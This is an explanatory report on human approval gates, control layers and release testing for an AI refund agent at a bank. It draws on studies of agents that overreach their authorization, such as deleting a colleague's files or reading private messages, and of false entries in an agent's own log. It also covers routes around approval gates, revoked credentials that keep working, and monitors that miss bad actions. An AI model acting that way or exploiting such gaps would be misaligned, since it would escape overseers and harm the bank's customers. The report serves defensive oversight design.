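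The gate can do the same with a digital fingerprint, or hash, a short string that software calculates from the details of an action. Changing any detail changes the fingerprint. When the officer accepts the coat refund, the approval records the fingerprint, the refund's reference number and an expiry time. Before paying, the gate recalculates the fingerprint and proceeds only if it matches, the approval hasn't expired and nobody has already used it. If someone changes 180 dollars to 1,800, the fingerprints differ and the gate blocks the payment.

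Many products don't ensure by default that the action they run is the one a person approved. Kodathala and colleagues could test eight approval mechanisms for this in their audit. In four, the action could change after approval. Three ran only the approved action, and one did so unless someone could write to its stored data. Developers can often fix this with their own code, so the bank should ask its vendor to demonstrate what happens when an amount is changed after approval.

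An approval can also be too broad from the start. An officer who clicks "allow all refunds for this shop" approves refunds that nobody has proposed yet. In effect, one officer has made a release decision during a busy shift. A batch approval is safer if it lists its contents. Zhao points out that one approval can cover several listed documents for one recipient and still be checkable afterwards. An officer could likewise approve ten double-charge refunds together if the screen shows all ten amounts and payees and the approval covers only those ten refunds.

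Even an exact approval can have effects the officer never saw. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) reports tests of a coding agent on a system set up to make this possible. In nine of 20 runs, the approved command also saved an edit the user hadn't meant to include, even though there was no attacker. Similarly, an approved refund could set off an old program that waives the customer's annual fee.

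*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to catch this inside a database. The software makes the approved change provisionally, lists everything that changed, and compares the list with what the application approved. If it finds an extra change, it cancels the whole operation. In a test on 206 public business tasks, it let every correct run through and blocked every incorrect change.

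This works for the dispute file, where the bank can cancel a change before making it permanent, but not for a payment that has already reached another bank. For payments, staff have to trace in advance what a refund triggers and show those effects on the officer's screen.

### Between approval and payment

The facts may change between the proposal and the payment. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent paying an invoice, where the company blocklists the vendor after someone approves the payment, but the old approval remains. In the coat case, the shop might refund the customer directly while the proposal waits in the queue. The customer would then get her money twice, even though the approval matched the proposal perfectly.

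The gate therefore repeats its checks just before it pays. It confirms that the agent's login is still valid, that the officer still has authority to approve 180 dollars, that the current ceiling allows the refund, and that the ledger shows no other refund. If any of these has changed, the refund goes back to the officer with the change marked.

Expiry times limit the same problem. The bank could let an approval lapse after ten minutes. Payment normally follows within seconds, so few officers would have to approve anything twice. The evidence needs its own time limit, because a proposal may wait in the queue for hours. The screen should fetch the ledger entries when the officer opens the case.

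The gate must also use each approval only once. If the connection drops after the gate sends the 180-dollar payment but before the payment system replies, a retry may pay the customer twice. Zhang and colleagues mark an approval as used before the first step that has an effect, so a crash can't make it usable again. At the bank, the gate would then look up that reference number in the payment system, and leave the case for a person if it got no answer. This occasionally delays a valid refund, but the customer can still get it later.

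Kodathala and colleagues found that five approval mechanisms would run an approved action twice if someone restored the agent's saved state to an earlier point. A bank might do this innocently after a server failure. The list of used approvals therefore has to be stored outside the agent's saved state.

To make the payment, the control layer creates a short-lived credential for this one refund, as He and Yu's prototype does for each action.

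The payment system records the payment, and the gate records the proposal, the version of the rules, the evidence on the screen, the officer's name and decision, and the fingerprint. The agent can keep its own log, but nobody should rely on it. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into the log an agent's software kept on itself. Checking that log's chain of fingerprints flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

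The bank also has to decide what each entry contains, because it can't rely on standards for that. Zhao notes that a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, lists the requested action as a minimum field but not details such as the recipient. An entry that reads "refund, approved" would satisfy that part of the draft without showing whether the officer approved 180 dollars or 1,800.

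### Second routes and gates that fail open

All of this protects the bank only if refunds can't be issued any other way. He and Yu assume that every change to the system passes through the gate, a condition they call closed execution. They enforce it by giving only the control layer credentials that can change anything. Their safety proof doesn't apply to a system that can be changed without going through the gate.

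Banks accumulate other routes around the gate besides overnight payment programs. A vendor's support engineer may have an emergency login, or a second agent may have its own connection to the payment system. Access to any one of these would let the refund agent bypass the gate. The payment system should accept the agent's refunds only from the gate, and staff who enter refunds by hand should use their own logins. The bank also has to find every other credential that can move money and either cancel it or make sure no agent can reach it.

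The gate will sometimes break, and when it does, the payment system must refuse refunds. Programmers who worry about delays may let the refunds through instead. If He and Yu's prototype can't read a proposal, complete a check or carry out an action properly, it refuses and records the failure. In Song's example of an agent that moderates product reviews, when the policy service is down, a review stays unpublished and waits for a person.

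Refusing refunds during an outage does little harm. An hour's outage holds up 50 refunds, which officers could check and enter by hand in two and a half hours of staff time. Refusing to freeze a stolen card can do far more harm, so the bank should choose the fallback separately for each action class. Where waiting is dangerous, the bank needs a person on duty who can act without the gate.

A gate can also fail open when someone grants a temporary exemption and nobody ends it. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for giving agents access to tools, makes drafts the default to prevent this. An administrator can allow automatic execution, but only for listed tools and for a limited time. For high-risk actions, the agent must also give a written justification, and the request must match an earlier check of its effects. After the permission expires, the server returns a draft and a reason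 for the refusal. If the bank allowed automatic refunds under 50 dollars for 30 days, the agent would go back to asking for approval on day 31 unless someone renewed the permission.

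## How well human approvers catch bad actions

Even if an approval gate holds every refund and pays exactly what the officer accepted, a harmful refund still goes through if the officer accepts it. The earlier calculations assumed that an officer catches 80% of wrong refunds, but in recent experiments with AI agents, people caught between 14% and 76% of bad actions. The rate depended heavily on what the screen showed them, and probably on how rare the bad actions were.

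### A trial with 1,053 testers

The lowest figure comes from Anthropic. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user before running most commands. In August 2026 the company began making "auto mode" the default. In this mode a second AI model checks commands and blocks those it judges dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for the change.

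Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

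Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

People also added little to the automated check. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They would have refused about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to auto mode's. Having a tester review every command after the automated check would have raised the total caught from 89% to 89.6%.

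In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This is weak evidence of careless review, because most prompts are for harmless commands that a perfect reviewer would also approve. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of permission prompts, which is stronger evidence, although they may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous.

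Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, versus 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the trial.

Anthropic sells the product and benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions. The announcement omits how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the trial, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the version at that time wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary commands from Anthropic's staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The company wrote then that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review on high-stakes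 infrastructure, and the August announcement still advises users to review changes to such infrastructure themselves.

### From coding commands to refunds and prescriptions

A dispute officer's job is to check refunds and answer for each one, while a programmer who gets a permission prompt is in the middle of other work and wants to return to it. The testers also had nothing to lose, since the code wasn't theirs. On these grounds, officers should do better than 13.6%.

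But the testers had an easier task in one respect, because anyone who can read a command that deletes a database can see that it is dangerous. Bad refunds are harder to spot because they look like good ones. A 900-dollar refund may be wrong only because the merchant never agreed to it, and the officer has to open the merchant's reply to find out. In a hospital, a dose that suits most adults can harm a patient with failing kidneys, and an approver can't tell this from the order alone.

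The 89% figure doesn't carry over either. Auto mode looks for commands that destroy things, can't be undone or reach outside the user's environment, and it can often recognise them from the command alone. An automated check on a refund would need the ledger and the bank's rules.

The trial gives a bank reason to worry about long runs of harmless requests. An officer who spends three minutes on each request reaches the fiftieth after two and a half hours, well before the end of a shift.

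### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how reviewers who trust a machine too much stop keeping their own understanding of the task, and how repeated requests make them less careful until they approve by reflex. A break may help a tired reviewer, but a rested reviewer can still believe a false reason that is well worded.

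Approvers may also get worse at catching bad actions over months of checking. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who only check a machine's work lose practice at doing the work. A dispute officer who hasn't investigated a case from scratch for a year may no longer know which details to doubt. The paper draws on decades of automation research but reports no new experiment.

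Field data from programming fit this account. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while comments on the code fell by 22%. The changes weren't getting smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period.

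The agents may have improved, in which case approving more of their work was reasonable. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they can't rule this out. They consider habit the better explanation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. The median time to review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests waited longer in the queue. A bank that tracks only the time between proposal and approval could therefore mistake a backlog for more careful review.

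People's own accounts of how they approve are more flattering. For Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Some of the results were:

| Answer | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| More willing to grant read-only access | 98.1% |
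| Check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant root access, meaning control of the whole computer | 56.1% |
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

The respondents were volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts and social media, and they described their own behaviour. One interviewee admitted that with three hours to a deadline, "I'm not going to read anything". Anthropic's usage data also suggest a gap between principle and practice. By June 2026, 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set up a standing rule that let the agent run any or nearly any command. The respondents and the Claude Code users are different groups, so the percentages don't directly contradict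 each other. Still, a bank shouldn't count on its officers to refuse an agent root access.

Standing permissions also cause harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to judge the action.

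### What approvers see, and how often it is bad

People are much better at catching bad actions when they have better evidence. In an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 actions proposed by an agent, half of them harmful. In one case, a user wanted an outside auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent asked to send the auditor a harmlessly named file that it had filled with raw invoice data several steps earlier. The request itself broke no rule, so a reviewer could catch the problem only by knowing where the file came from.

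Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, assembled into a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

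Most of the improvement came from showing the evidence at all. With 20 people per screen, the further gain from assembling it could be chance. Assembling the evidence made no difference when the harm depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such actions on each screen. At the bank, such a chain might be a customer splitting one large false claim into several small ones.

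Better evidence also made people refuse more harmless actions. If officers refused 14% of harmless proposals, as volunteers did with the best screen, they would wrongly deny refunds to about 56 of the bank's customers each day. Officers would probably refuse fewer, since half the actions the volunteers saw were harmful.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. In a second group, a model handled eight routine actions and asked participants about the other ten, including all seven that overreached. This group blocked 53.9%.

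A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of the overreach, because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Some of these approvals did little harm, since the most popular overreach was a call to the airport to confirm a flight. The group still felt as much in control as the other groups did.

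| Experiment | Approvers | Share of actions that were bad | Bad actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approving every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 39% | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, four screens | 80 volunteers | 50% | 45% to 76% |

People caught the smallest share of bad actions in the experiment where bad actions were rarest. This doesn't prove that rarity was the cause, because the experiments differed in many other ways and none of them varied how often bad actions occurred. But most real refunds are fine, so the bank has more reason to expect a low catch rate like Anthropic's than the higher rates in the other experiments.

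### The refund agent's daily load

Officers spend 20 hours a day reviewing the refund agent's 400 daily proposals at three minutes each. If 1% of the proposals are harmful, that is four a day. About 3.5 of those would go out each day if officers catch 13.6%, compared with about 0.4 if an automated check catches 89%. These catch rates come from coding commands, so the example is an illustration, not a forecast for any bank.

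At the lower catch rate, the officers stop one harmful refund every two days. Each one they stop takes about 37 hours of work, or 1,470 dollars at 40 dollars an hour. At the 80% rate assumed earlier, each would cost 250 dollars. The value of human approval therefore depends on the catch rate, which few institutions have measured.

Managers may be tempted to cut the 20 hours. One officer working eight hours without breaks would have 72 seconds for each of the 400 refunds. At 16 seconds each, the time volunteers spent on the shortest screen, the officer could finish in under two hours, and the audit record would still show 400 human approvals.

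### Safeguard, formality or automated check

Many people regard human approval as a necessary safeguard. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents are flexible by design, so nobody can list every way they might fail before deployment, and someone has to judge their actions as they happen. An officer may also notice things that no rule mentions, such as a customer's letter that reads as if someone else had dictated it. These arguments show why the bank needs good judgement when it approves an agent's actions, but Mitchell and colleagues stress that having a person approve them doesn't guarantee it.

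A harsher view is that approval is a formality that shifts blame. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a user's opinion post on Futurium, a forum hosted by the European Commission, calls this arrangement "human-as-shield". The post describes a radiologist who signs off a thousand AI readings in a shift and is liable for them, though nobody has done the thinking the signature is supposed to represent. A bank that gave one officer all 400 refunds to approve, then disciplined that officer for missing bad ones, would fit the description.

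The volunteers who saw assembled evidence stopped three-quarters of harmful actions in about half a minute each, so the post goes too far when it calls effective human review structurally impossible. Its main evidence is that a leading law firm filed briefs citing cases that AI had invented, which shows that careful people can fail but not that they always do. Whether approval is a formality depends on how much time, information and authority an officer has, and a bank can change all of these.

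The third position is to let software review everything and send people only the exceptions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft argued in a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should reach a human reviewer. The blogger Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying that the main risks with Claude Code's auto mode are "far lower than the average human reviewer". According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the default on every Claude Code plan by late 2026.

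But automated checkers do badly when nobody has told them the rules. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the checkers in Claude Code and two rival products. In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old files from a project, and the agent proposed deleting a colleague's files too. Across such tasks, the three checkers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authorization. Of these 143 actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read.

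When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the checkers' miss rate on the same actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the share of permitted actions they blocked fell from 10–42% to 2–3%. Using a stronger model did not make up for missing rules. It missed slightly more actions in two of the products, and in Claude Code the apparent improvement came entirely from the model refusing to answer, which the product treats as a block. The results with the added rules are best-case because the researchers used the same rules to mark the answers.

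At the bank, a checker without written rules might let through about three of the four harmful refunds, little better than Anthropic's testers. With written rules, it might let through at most one. Much of what an experienced officer knows, such as which merchants always contest a claim, isn't written down, and the bank would have to write it down before software could apply it.

An automated reviewer may also share the agent's errors. The Futurium post argues that a monitor built on the same model as the agent will have the same weaknesses. A test of AI peer review supports a weaker claim, that AI systems share some weaknesses. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93, so the errors they missed only partly overlapped. The seven errors they all missed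 were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. If a dispute file lacks the merchant's reply, the agent and its checker may both fail to notice.

In one of the small tests in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI reviewer checked the same faulty program five times. Each time it flagged something harmless and missed the real fault. Running one checker repeatedly is therefore a poor defence. Using a model from another company is better, though that model is still not independent.

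A checker also has to look things up. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on financial briefs that each contained one wrong figure. The reviewer caught none of the errors without access to the companies' records, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations and whatever the agent has read from auto mode's checker, so that neither can persuade it to approve an action. The bank can give its checker the live ledger but withhold the customer's letter and the agent's reason.

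If the bank sends flagged refunds to officers, it has to decide whether they can overrule the checker. Suppose the checker flags 89% of harmful refunds and 0.4% of good ones. Officers would review about five cases a day, taking 15 minutes in total. If they wrongly approved 24% of the harmful ones, as volunteers did with the best screen, about 1.3 harmful refunds would go out each day, three times as many as if the checker's block were final. But a final block would deny refunds to one or two honest customers a day. The bank could let one officer uphold a block but require two to overrule it.

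Sending unflagged refunds without an officer's review would require a separate release decision. Until that decision is made, the checker can only add to the officers' review.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The argument for fewer prompts is that reviewers' attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system whose reviewer checks five actions a day with one whose reviewer checks 500, and argues that the second is less safe because the reviewer will be approving actions by reflex when the malicious one arrives. An attacker could cause this by flooding the bank with small disputes. But in Yan's experiment, the groups with fewer prompts caught no more bad actions than the group that saw every action. Eighteen actions may be too few to tire anyone, so the result doesn't refute the idea.

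There is better evidence for choosing and presenting prompts well. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers approved fewer harmful actions when they saw the exact action, and fewer still when they also saw the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps. The bank could therefore start by showing officers the merchant's reply and the customer's recent refunds, and reduce the number of prompts later through release decisions. For large refunds, it could also ask officers to enter the amount they think is right before showing them the agent's figure. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, but they warn that users may dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI.

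Planted test cases are the most direct way to measure how well officers catch bad refunds. The bank adds fake refunds with known faults to the queue, and the gate blocks them from being paid. With four a day, officers would spend 12 extra minutes daily, and the bank would have 100 results after 25 working days. If officers caught 80 of them, their true catch rate would probably be between 71% and 87%. When officers miss cases, the bank can give them a break, a different task or retraining.

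AI companies themselves have not published such a test of their human reviewers, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which proposes planting flaws to see how many get past both the AI monitors and the people behind them. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that planted cases measure only how well people detect the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. The bank should keep adding new kinds of error, drawn from real losses and customers' complaints.

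Limits on reviewing time address fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. Yu and colleagues suggest rechecking long runs of approvals by one reviewer. Given the drop Anthropic saw after 50 prompts, the bank might cap a session at 50 refunds, so its officers would share eight sessions a day. Between sessions they could investigate disputes from scratch, which would also maintain their skills. None of these studies tested whether a break restores the catch rate, so the bank should compare results on planted cases early and late in a session. A minimum time per refund is easier to enforce but less effective, because an officer can wait out a timer without reading anything.

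Officers also need to be able to reject a refund without penalty. If the bank ranks them by disputes closed, or makes them write a page for each rejection and nothing for an approval, it encourages them to approve. Mitchell and colleagues advise removing such targets and not letting anyone who benefits from an output approve it. There is little direct evidence, mostly cases of people, like Salerno and colleagues' interviewee, who stop reading under deadline pressure. Rewarding rejections would instead leave honest customers waiting for their money. The bank can guard against both problems by counting the planted cases an officer misses and the good refunds the officer turns down.

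Scores like these are also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. Approvers who fear for their jobs will learn to spot the planted cases instead of the bad refunds. The bank would get more accurate scores if it reported them for the whole team and used individual results only to offer rest or training.

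## Testing the controls and deciding what to release

Before the refund agent can pay anything without an officer's approval, the bank has to find out whether the control layer works and whether the agent decides refunds well enough. People easily treat these as one question because a pilot that goes well for a few weeks seems to settle both.

The controls and the agent's accuracy limit different losses. If the 50-dollar ceiling and the daily limit work, the bank can lose at most 20,000 dollars in a day. The loss on an ordinary day depends on the agent's accuracy. If 1% of its refunds are wrong, the bank loses at most 200 dollars that day. If the agent never tried to pay 51 dollars during a pilot and nobody pressed the stop switch, 3,000 correct refunds are no evidence that the 20,000-dollar cap holds. A gate that blocks every 51-dollar refund will still let the agent pay 45 dollars to a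 customer who is lying.

The two questions also need different kinds of evidence. A single 51-dollar refund that gets through proves that the ceiling has a flaw, which an engineer can find and fix. To judge the agent, the bank needs to know how often it makes mistakes, because even a good agent makes some and one wrong refund proves little.

How much permission an agent should have depends on more than its skill at a task. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how ExxonMobil rates what an agent can do separately from what it may do, with five levels for each. The company sets the permissions of two systems one level below their ability. One can find and repair gaps in drilling data on its own, but a person approves the consequential repairs because a bad one could corrupt other systems. The other helps engineers with about 20,000 field reports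 a year and only gives advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well. ExxonMobil can change either system's permissions without reassessing its ability. The paper gives no error rates, so it doesn't show that the practice prevents losses.

### Six acceptance tests

The bank can test its control layer in the order below. Tests of forbidden actions come first because timing a stop switch is of little use if refunds can bypass the gate. The numbers are examples, since no standard sets them for AI agents.

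| Test | What the bank does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions | Sends 12 kinds of forbidden request by each of five routes, along with 20 permitted refunds | All 60 forbidden requests fail and all 20 permitted refunds go through |
| Revocation | Cancels the agent's credential and keeps trying to use it, in 20 separate runs | No refund goes out after one minute and no file opens after ten |
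| Reconstruction | Gives an outsider 20 past payments and the audit record | The outsider explains all 20 within a day and spots every entry that testers removed |
| Stop drill | Stops the agent while 50 refunds are in progress | Staff find every refund finished, not started, or on a list they can clear that day |
| Undoing a change | Reverses 50 refunds and the edits to their dispute files | Every file matches its earlier copy and the money is back in two working days |
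| Loss of the model supplier | Blocks the vendor's connection for a working day without warning | No dispute misses its deadline and the backlog clears in two working days |

The bank tests the forbidden actions with synthetic transactions, which are invented disputes with made-up customers and known right answers. They include a refund of 50.01 dollars, a second refund of the same charge, a payment to an account outside the dispute and the 401st refund of the day. The test also needs permitted refunds, because otherwise a gate that refused everything would pass.

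A script should send these requests using the agent's credential. If a tester instead asks the agent to pay 51 dollars and it declines, its refusal doesn't show whether the gate would have blocked the payment.

The bank runs these tests in a separate environment, with copies of the case system and the payment system but no real money. UK trading firms must already test their algorithms away from the systems they trade on, under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the Financial Conduct Authority enforces. They may use a vendor's test environment but remain fully responsible for the testing. Each year they must also test their systems at twice the highest volume of the past six months. These rules don't cover refund agents, but a bank could borrow the volume test to check that its daily limit still counts correctly under load.

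A test environment can be misleading because it contains a key to the live system, as PocketOS's did, or because its permissions differ from the live ones. In the second case, the bank may test a limit that nobody has switched on in production. It can check for this by repeating a few tests on the live system, with small refunds to accounts it owns.

### Revocation and reconstruction

A cancelled credential can keep working for some time. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that this happens with Microsoft's login service because a system that receives an access token checks its signature and expiry time without contacting the service again. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* page for Azure DevOps, its tools for software teams, warns that the system may take up to an hour to react when someone deletes a user's account. A faster Microsoft method sends out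 such changes as they happen, but the company's general page on continuous access evaluation still allows delays of up to 15 minutes.

At its normal pace, the refund agent would pay 50 refunds in that hour, or up to 2,500 dollars. An attacker using its credential could spend the whole day's 20,000 dollars in minutes, so the bank needs a stricter pass mark for payments than for reading files. The bank can meet that mark by having the payment system check with the control layer before every refund. It repeats the test 20 times because the delay varies.

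The reconstruction test checks whether the audit record makes sense to someone who didn't build it. Meghji, a former chief innovation officer of the FDIC, suggests in *The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code* that bank directors ask for any single decision an AI system made yesterday, with the model, version, inputs and reviewer. The bank should pick the 20 payments for the test from the payment system's ledger, in case the agent's log is missing some.

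The outsider also needs to notice when evidence is missing. Zhao proposes testing auditors by deleting fields and records from a complete set, then counting how often they correctly say they can't tell. Nobody has yet run Zhao's test, but the bank can try the idea by removing three entries from a copy of its log. If an auditor confidently explains a payment whose approval record was removed, they have assumed that the system did what it should have done.

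### Stopping, undoing and losing the supplier

If the agent stops after paying a customer but before closing the dispute, an officer may see an open case and pay again. Meghji warns that taking AI offline in the middle of payments without a fallback is itself an operational incident. He recommends several steps before a full stop, so the bank could first slow the agent, then restrict it to simple cases, then send every refund to an officer. The drill should cover each step.

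The FCA's rules require a trading firm to be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately and to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading. Many banks may not be ready for such a drill. Meghji cites a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of US bankers named stop protocols for AI, or reporting AI failures to regulators, as the area where their institutions were least prepared.

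To undo a change, the bank needs a copy of each record made before the agent altered it. The test shows whether staff can restore the files, but it is weak evidence of whether the bank can recover mistaken refunds. Synthetic refunds go to the bank's own accounts, so the bank will always get them back, but real customers may have spent theirs. The earlier estimate that the bank could recover half of a bad day's losses should therefore come from its records of past mistaken refunds.

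Losing the supplier tests the bank's staffing as much as its software. Suppose the bank has five dispute officers who work a combined 40 hours a day. Without the agent, each dispute takes them ten minutes, so they finish 240 of the day's 400 disputes and leave 160. If the agent returns the next day, they can review its drafts for the backlog and the new cases in 28 of their 40 hours. An outage of twelve working days, like the one in June, would leave 1,920 disputes waiting. The bank can release small refunds before it passes this test, as long as it keeps enough officers to do the work by hand.

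### Shadow trials

In a shadow trial, the agent works on live cases, and the bank compares its output with what people did but never uses that output. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for small and medium-sized companies, makes this the most important part of a 90-day plan for introducing an agent. Such trials can reveal missing data, unreliable connections between systems, employees' unrecorded corrections and needless escalations. Hospitals run similar "silent trials" of clinical AI.

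Officers must not see the agent's draft during the trial, because it could influence them. For the same reason, a good record at the approval gate can't replace a shadow trial. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. That is evidence against the suggestion in *The Read-Only Ratchet*, a tianpan.co blog post, that an agent shows it understands its task when people approve more than 90% of its proposals.

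When the agent and the officer disagree, a senior officer decides which answer was right without knowing who gave each one. The bank should also check some cases where they agree, since a false letter may have fooled both. The bank discovers some mistakes only when a merchant objects weeks later, so it has to wait before counting a case as correct.

### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the agent gets every case in the trial right. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, because a run of good cases can be luck. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

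(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and calculates the exact numbers of cases:

| Failure rate the trial can rule out | Clean cases needed | Time at 400 a day | Wrong refunds at that rate |
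|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | Less than a day | Four a day |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7.5 days | Two a week |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 75 working days | One every five weeks |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | Three years | One a year |

So 300 clean cases support a limit of 1%, and 3,000 support 0.1%. Only cases in the action class the bank wants to release count. If 100 of the bank's 400 daily disputes are double charges of up to 50 dollars, collecting 300 of them takes three days and collecting 3,000 takes six weeks.

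The bank can choose between these totals with the earlier break-even formula, again assuming that officers catch 80% of wrong refunds and that a review costs 2 dollars. At a failure rate of 1%, reviewing a 50-dollar refund prevents an average loss of 40 cents, so 300 clean cases are enough to justify dropping the review. Reviewing a 900-dollar refund at the same failure rate prevents an average loss of 7.20 dollars, so the bank should keep the review. At a failure rate of 0.1%, that average falls to 72 cents and the bank could drop the review, but it would need 3,000 clean cases to support that rate.

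The bank must set the number of test cases before it starts testing. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a study of robot skills, calculates that a skill with a 1% failure rate has a 37% chance of completing a 100-run exam without a failure. With three attempts, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 75%. The study then retested four skills that had scored close to the pass mark, each on 300 new layouts. Their safety failure rates ranged from almost zero to 3–4%, and one had probably failed its original exam through bad luck.

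A rule that allows one failure is less likely to reject a good agent, but it takes about 475 cases to support the same 1%. *AgentAssay* (2026) recommends a third verdict, "inconclusive", for results that neither meet the pass mark nor rule it out. In one example with 50 trials and a pass mark of 85%, the true pass rate could have been as low as 78.9%, so the result was inconclusive. The bank should treat an inconclusive result as a reason to keep requiring officers' approval.

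### Rare, clustered and provoked errors

The trial would take too long to rule out rare errors. An error that affects one refund in 100,000 takes three years to rule out, and the vendor will have replaced the model by then. This hardly matters if the error could cost the bank only 50 dollars, but if it could empty an account, the bank needs a ceiling that makes that impossible, however many cases the trial handles correctly.

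Clustering makes a trial look larger than it is. If the agent misreads one shop's statements, it will probably misread all of them, so 25 disputes with that shop provide less information than 25 independent cases. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per cluster and ρ measures how similar their results are. With 25 disputes from each of 12 shops and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 300 cases are then equivalent to about 88 independent ones and support a limit of only about 3.4%. Kaur notes that this correction is approximate. The bank can reduce the problem by taking ten cases a day for six weeks, from as many merchants as possible, instead of three days' worth at once.

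The rule of three assumes that future cases will resemble the tested ones. Its most serious problem is errors that someone provokes, because an attacker looks for cases that differ from those tested. Kaur shows that a clean result on one mix of cases places no limit on the failure rate in another unless some assumption connects the two. A customer who finds a sentence that makes the agent pay can reuse it in every complaint, so the agent's failure rate could be near zero in March and 100% on that customer's disputes in April.

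The bank therefore needs people to attack the agent and its controls, and has to count their work differently. An expert who tries 100 prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. Kaur recommends testing the attackers' skill on a system with a known weakness. The bank could secretly switch off the refund ceiling in one copy of the test environment and see whether the attackers notice.

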